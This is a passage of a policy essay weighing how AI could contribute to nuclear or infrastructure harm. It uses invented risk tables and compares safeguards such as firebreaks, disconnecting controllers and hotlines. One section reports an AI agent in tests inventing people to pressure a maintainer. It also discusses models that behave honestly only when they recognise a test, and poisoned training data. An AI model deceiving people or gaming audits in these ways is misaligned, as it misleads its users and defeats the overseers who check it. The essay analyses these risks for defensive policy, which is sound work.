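A 12-point shift in opinion is not evidence that AI could talk an officer into launching a missile. People can change a survey answer without risk and without anyone else's agreement. Officers and plant operators who do something dangerous risk their careers and other people's lives, have written procedures to follow, and may need a colleague to act with them. An average shift is also weak evidence of whether any particular person would go that far.

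In experiments, AI has persuaded people to take real actions, but these were easy, legal and cheap. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points in another. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a message that changes minds may not be the one that gets people to act. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI raised the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity by 21.3 percentage points, 14.7 points more than professional canvassers did.

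Staff are vulnerable mainly because a false description can make a harmful act look routine, so an attacker may not need to change anyone's opinions. The engineer at Binance thought he was taking a coding test, and he did what any applicant would do. Persuasion experiments don't test this kind of deception, so phishing studies and records of real thefts are much better evidence about the danger.

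### When the model itself is lying

A person was responsible for the lie in all of these cases. A model might also deceive people by itself. The agent in the British tests did so to finish a test, inventing several people to pressure a software maintainer. No developer or tester has reported the kind of lie the takeover argument predicts, in which a model deceives an official or plant operator to serve some larger aim of its own.

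Most checks would work as well against a deceptive AI model as against a human attacker. A disposable virtual machine isolates malicious code, and calling a supervisor back exposes a cloned voice, whether a person or a model is responsible. But threats of sanctions or prison might have no effect on a model.

The bigger difference is that the deception could come from a tool that officials already trust. If a model that summarises intelligence produces slanted summaries, authentication will confirm only that they came from the approved software. A second office that uses the same model may get the same slant and appear to confirm the first office's summaries. The hidden persuasion in Velez's experiment failed partly because its subject seldom came up, but an analyst who asks for a summary of enemy troop movements has already raised the subject.

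Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by comparing the chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. This method should work well against a company that has changed its chatbot's instructions, but less well against a model that could recognize tests and answered honestly only during tests. Claude Mythos 5 already reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, though it was often wrong.

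A rule that keeps AI out of intelligence summaries and nuclear briefings would help more against a deceptive model than against a human forger, because it would remove the model from its trusted position even if nobody discovered the deception. But the rule would have to cover advice, which no existing pledge bars, and officials could still consult the same model on their own phones.

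## How to weigh the routes and choose safeguards

No government or utility can act against every route at once. A water company that trains its staff to check phone calls has less money left for securing its controllers, and diplomats who spend a year on a pledge about launch authority have less time for anything else. One way to compare the options takes four steps:

1. List the routes by which AI could cause harm.
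2. Estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Estimate how much of each risk an access ban, or any other safeguard, would remove.
4. Change the estimates and see which conclusions survive.

The last step matters most, because nobody has good figures for the second and third.

### What share of the risk a ban removes

In an invented country, direct control accounts for 2 units of risk, hacking for 5, deception for 2 and misleading AI advice for 1. A unit combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The country bans AI from operating weapons and infrastructure, and most operators obey.

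| Route (invented figures) | Units of risk | Share the ban removes | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 2 | 90 per cent | 1.8 |
| Hacking | 5 | 10 per cent | 0.5 |
| Deception | 2 | None | 0 |
| Misleading advice | 1 | None | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 23 per cent | 2.3 |

The conclusion that most of the risk would remain under the ban is robust. Direct control would have to rise from 2 units to 8.75, more than the other three routes together, before the ban removed half of the total. The exact share removed is much more sensitive to the assumptions. If the ban also covered AI advice and removed 80 per cent of the risk from that advice, the total reduction would be 31 per cent. The list leaves out states' fears of losing their second-strike capability, and if these added 2 units, the original ban would remove only 19 per cent.

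It is harder to say whether the ban is the best choice. A programme to secure industrial controllers would remove 2.5 units of risk if it halved the hacking risk, slightly more than the ban would. If it cut the hacking risk by 40 per cent, it would remove 2 units, less than the ban. Nobody can predict the programme's effect that precisely, so a government with these numbers should treat the two as roughly equal and compare their costs.

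Real estimates of this kind are rare. Oliver Guest guesses that delegated launch authority accounts for 30 per cent of the nuclear risk that AI adds. If he is right, a ban that removed 90 per cent of that share would cut the added risk by 27 per cent, or by less if we count excessive trust in AI warnings separately.

### Rare disasters and frequent accidents

In a second invented example, AI has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, and hackers have a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an industrial accident that kills 100. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year from the war and 10 from the accident. Over a decade, the accident would probably happen at least once and the war almost certainly would not. Officials who judge risk by experience would therefore worry more about the smaller danger.

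The war would remain the larger expected loss unless its yearly probability fell below 1 in 10 million, which is the ceiling Saltini and Pan suggested for accidental launch. In this example, a state at that ceiling would face the same expected loss from accidental war as from hacked industrial plants.

A danger can still be serious when its probability is uncertain. If an analyst thinks 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million are equally plausible, the average is about 1 in 200,000, which means about 500 expected deaths a year. The higher estimate accounts for almost all of that average, even though it may well be wrong.

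This arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone can win an argument by imagining a large enough disaster. It helps to require a step-by-step account of the disaster that other people can dispute, and to ask what a safeguard would change. A 1 per cent cut in the invented nuclear risk would save 10 expected deaths a year, as many as preventing all the industrial accidents. But nobody could confirm that a policy had achieved that cut, whereas a utility can count how many of its controllers are still connected to the internet.

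Many organisations avoid such small probabilities by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. That can reverse the ranking, because a millionfold difference in deaths may become a difference of only three points in severity. The accident might score 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which gives 10, while the war scores 1 and 5, which gives 5.

The same problem affects the first example. If its units measure expected deaths, hacking could account for 5 of the 10 only if it included attacks on nuclear warning systems, because attacks on water plants would add very little to the total. Separate tables for nuclear weapons and infrastructure would be better, especially as different people are responsible for each.

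Testing could improve some of the estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software and the people using it. It also recommends stricter oversight for early warning than for modelling how warheads age. These tests would measure how often people accept a false warning in an exercise, which is much more useful than a general impression that they trust machines. They would be little help in predicting how a president would behave in a real crisis. Saltini and Pan note that even in civilian nuclear power, where the method is decades old, it struggles to account for human error and organisations' safety culture.

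### How the routes interact

Adding up the routes ignores their overlap, since an AI system that operates a plant also gives intruders something new to hijack. CISA warns that AI can add "internet-exposed attack paths" to industrial systems, and that some devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Keeping AI out of the controls therefore also prevents some hacking, which is why the ban in the first example removes a tenth of the hacking risk.

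A regulator could estimate that share by counting plants. If 200 plants in a region already have controllers on the internet, and another 25 would connect theirs to install AI, a ban would reduce the number of exposed plants by 11 per cent, from 225 to 200. It would not protect the 200 plants already online, including any like the water systems that hackers attacked in July.

The benefit of the ban also depends on whether it removes the AI's connection to the plant or only its authority to act. An AI that only gives advice can still give intruders a way in if it has a permanent link to the plant's network. CISA encourages operators to send data out to the AI instead, so that the AI never has standing access. Operators still need to protect that data, because an attacker could study it to plan more precise damage.

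Nuclear command has the same weakness. According to the Federation, attackers could plant a hidden flaw through poisoned training data or altered code, or feed an AI tool inputs that distort its analysis of a warning. An attacker who couldn't forge a president's codes might therefore still compromise the software that advises him. To remove this risk, a ban on AI launch authority would also have to cover AI used for warning and advice.

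Hacking and deception can also reinforce each other without any AI in the controls. If hackers black out a city during a tense week, people will find a fake video of an enemy general easier to believe. The Binance thieves used deception to get into one employee's computer, then used that computer to get into others.

Interactions can also reduce harm. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) describes how a dramatic AI accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. On a smaller scale, developers tightened their monitoring after the break-ins during tests in 2026.

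Safeguards also overlap. In the first example, the ban alone removes 2.3 units and halving the hacking risk alone removes 2.5. Together they remove 4.55, less than the sum of 4.8, because the ban already prevents some of the hacking that the second measure would have stopped.

### Safeguards for each route

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
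| Automated firebreaks in nuclear command | Direct control and some hacking | They might block a genuine order | Crews override them in exercises, or AI output reaches nuclear systems by another network |
| Longer decision time | Misleading advice, deception and hacked warning systems | The state must trust its weapons to survive a first strike | Exercises still demand a decision within minutes, or rivals put more missiles on alert |
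| Taking PLCs off the internet | Hacking by people or by AI | Engineers lose easy remote access | Scanning services still list the controllers, or programs change without a work order |
| Tested manual operation | AI errors, hacking and deception at plants | Staff time and less efficient running during drills | Drills take longer than supplies would last, or only a few employees know the procedure |
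| Authenticated hotlines | Forged messages and misread events | Equipment and permanent staff on both sides | Test calls go unanswered, or leaders use ordinary phones |
| Limits on who can use the most capable models | Hacking, deception and AI acting by itself | Some defenders and researchers lose access too | Open-weight models do as well in attack tests, or thieves obtain a restricted model |

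Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation, but leaves their design open. One version might block any command to a nuclear system, even one from the main controller, unless it came with a code that only a person can enter. Armed forces would probably want a way to override the firebreak, since their weapons must work when the president orders their use, and an intruder would look for that override first. A firebreak also could not stop a president who entered the right code because of bad advice.

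Longer decision time protects against more of the routes. It gives officials time to expose a fake video, check an AI's assessment against the original data, or find out whether somebody has tampered with a sensor. Kimball wants nuclear states to stop planning for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack will be hard to convince, and AI that helps find submarines will make it harder. Hypersonic weapons will also make longer decision time harder to achieve, if Singer is right about how much they shorten the warning.

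The NSA and its partners advise owners of industrial controllers to start with an inventory of their equipment, then block outside connections to the controllers and, where suitable, install one-way gateways, which let data out of the plant but not in. Warning signs include activity at unusual hours and connections from computers that engineers don't use for this work. A small utility may find it cheap to disconnect a modem but expensive to send an engineer to a remote pumping station for each adjustment.

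Being able to run equipment by hand helps no matter what caused the failure. CISA wants any AI-enabled process to have a fail-safe that returns it to ordinary automation or manual control, and recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses. A written plan for manual operation also needs to be tested in a drill. If a town's water tower holds 12 hours of supply and the staff need 20 hours to get the pumps running by hand, the town will run out of water, and the staff would find this out in advance only through a drill.

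Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it carried text instead of voice. Encryption and authentication can now prove that a message came from the other government, which would defeat a cloned voice, but they can't prove that the message is true, as Russia's "dirty bomb" calls showed. A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

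*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three measures to limit access to dangerous AI by "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced AI chips to stop smuggling, developers would protect their models' trained parameters from theft, and companies would build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use. Large states with their own chips and developers would still have their models, and states already carry out much of the serious hacking of infrastructure.

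### The November 2026 outages

Security measures can cause the disruption they are supposed to prevent. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures between 11 and 17 November that affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that a cyberattack caused the failures or that they were connected, and nobody has found a common cause.

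The NSA outage is the best evidence about hurried patching. In October, AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and officials urged everyone to update quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems could not "come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself mentioned only "routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Both statements could be true if the patch was part of the scheduled work. In that case, AI contributed to the outage by helping to find flaws faster than people could safely fix them, without operating or attacking any system.

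The largest disruption, on 13 November, had a different origin. The FAA stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours after radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, had tried and failed to install a router on 21 October. They returned in November and pushed ahead with the installation despite continuing trouble from a flaw in a fibre-optic line. The router then flooded the network with messages. L3Harris, the contractor, blamed two incompatible types of router and said that moving a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026).

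This case shows how the effects of one change at a remote site can spread through a network. It was an upgrade, not a security patch, so it isn't evidence that AI-driven patching grounds aircraft. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, but the failed attempt in October had been a warning.

Utilities face the same difficulty. Sabin reports that testing and upgrading industrial systems can interrupt services that must keep running, and that unexpected network traffic alone can disrupt the equipment. Delaying upgrades is also risky. According to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe, hackers use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it fixes, so publishing a patch also helps attackers find systems that don't have it yet.

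A plant might compare expected downtime to decide whether to install a security update immediately or test it for a week first. In an invented example, installing it immediately has a 2 per cent chance of stopping the plant for a day, an expected downtime of 0.02 days. Testing would remove that risk but leave a 0.1 per cent chance that attackers use the flaw in the meantime and stop the plant for ten days, an expected downtime of 0.01 days, so testing first is better. If the controller is on the internet and the chance of attack that week is 1 per cent, the expected downtime from waiting rises to 0.1 days and the plant should update immediately.

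Disconnecting the controller therefore gives owners time to test the patch. The agencies advise owners of Siemens controllers to isolate the equipment, patch it as soon as possible, and test updates before using them on a live system.

### What to do first

Kimball comes close to putting a ban first. His list of steps starts with a formal commitment by the major nuclear states to human control over nuclear use, ideally in a binding agreement, though he doesn't think this is enough. To show that a ban should come first, its supporters need to identify a state that might otherwise automate its launch decisions and explain why that state would comply. But Singer thinks Biden and Xi reached their agreement easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide. If he is right, the agreement removed very little risk.

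Supporters of a ban can reply that a promise takes little effort and is easier to make before anyone has built the forbidden system. This is a good reason to adopt a ban early, but supporters would also have to show that it addresses the main danger and that leaders won't treat the job as finished once they have signed. Saltini and Pan fear that leaders will, and Shanahan thinks the consensus on launch decisions already overshadows the problem of false confidence in information shaped by AI.

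Supporters of a ban on AI control of power or water plants would have to show that such control causes more harm than it prevents, since software that runs pumps well may also prevent accidents. A narrower ban is easier to defend. CISA writes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. Plants could follow that advice and still use AI to predict when a pump will need repair.

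People who would harden systems first have the best evidence that the problem they want to fix exists. Attackers are looking for exposed controllers now, and disconnecting a controller protects it from criminals, foreign states and stray AI agents. But this group still has to show that hardening also reduces the worst outcomes, since securing every water plant would not make an AI's advice to a president more reliable. They also have to explain how utilities will afford it, because those with the weakest security often have the smallest budgets. Sabin mentions recent efforts by the White House, AI companies and security organisations to lower the cost, but it's too early to know how many small utilities they will reach.

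Restricting the most capable models could reduce hacking, deception and break-ins by AI itself, but the case for starting there depends on attackers needing those models. The Frenos tests cast doubt on this, because one open-weight model planned attacks better than three supposed frontier models. A limit based on general reputation would have missed that model. Governments would have to test for the dangerous skill itself before a developer released the parameters, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Restrictions may already be too late for phishing, because models from 2024 matched human experts at it.

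It is possible to support strict limits on models without supporting an access ban, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their strategy. They write that "carefully integrating AI into command and control" is increasingly essential to military strength. Alongside the limits, they describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. They recommend clear rules of escalation and building data centres far from cities. But an attack on a data centre could start the kind of crisis in which a false alarm is most dangerous. Anyone who adopts the whole strategy would therefore have to show that the limits on models prevent more harm than the threats of sabotage create.

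The fourth position treats the harms as one interacting problem, a "polycrisis". Bales breaks this position into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will do much more damage together than separately, and the combined damage will be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His main mechanism is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, unemployment and inequality cause unrest, and constant emergencies leave institutions with little spare capacity, as Covid did to British hospitals at its peaks.

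Bales also writes that in a society already in this condition, AI-enabled hacking might make it hard to keep advanced weapons out of an AI's reach. An access ban that works in a stable country with well-staffed security agencies might then fail when people need it most.

He aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and sets aside, for example, the possibility that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Before this view could guide policy, its supporters would have to show that harmful interactions are strong and outweigh the helpful ones. November's outages offer little support. Several important systems failed within a week, but nobody has shown that one failure made another worse. However, the outages are a weak test because no enemy was trying to exploit them.

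Strong interactions between the routes could change which safeguard comes first. In the first invented example, the total rises to 14 units if we add 4 for harm that happens only when hacking and deception combine, such as a blackout that makes a fake threat believable. The ban prevents a tenth of the hacking and so removes a tenth of this new risk, which means the share of the total risk that it removes falls from 23 to 19 per cent. A programme that halves hacking also halves the new risk, so its share rises from 25 to 32 per cent. The two measures are no longer about equal. Training staff to recognise deception would gain in the same way as the programme, but the ban would gain instead if the worst combinations involved AI that people had already put in control.
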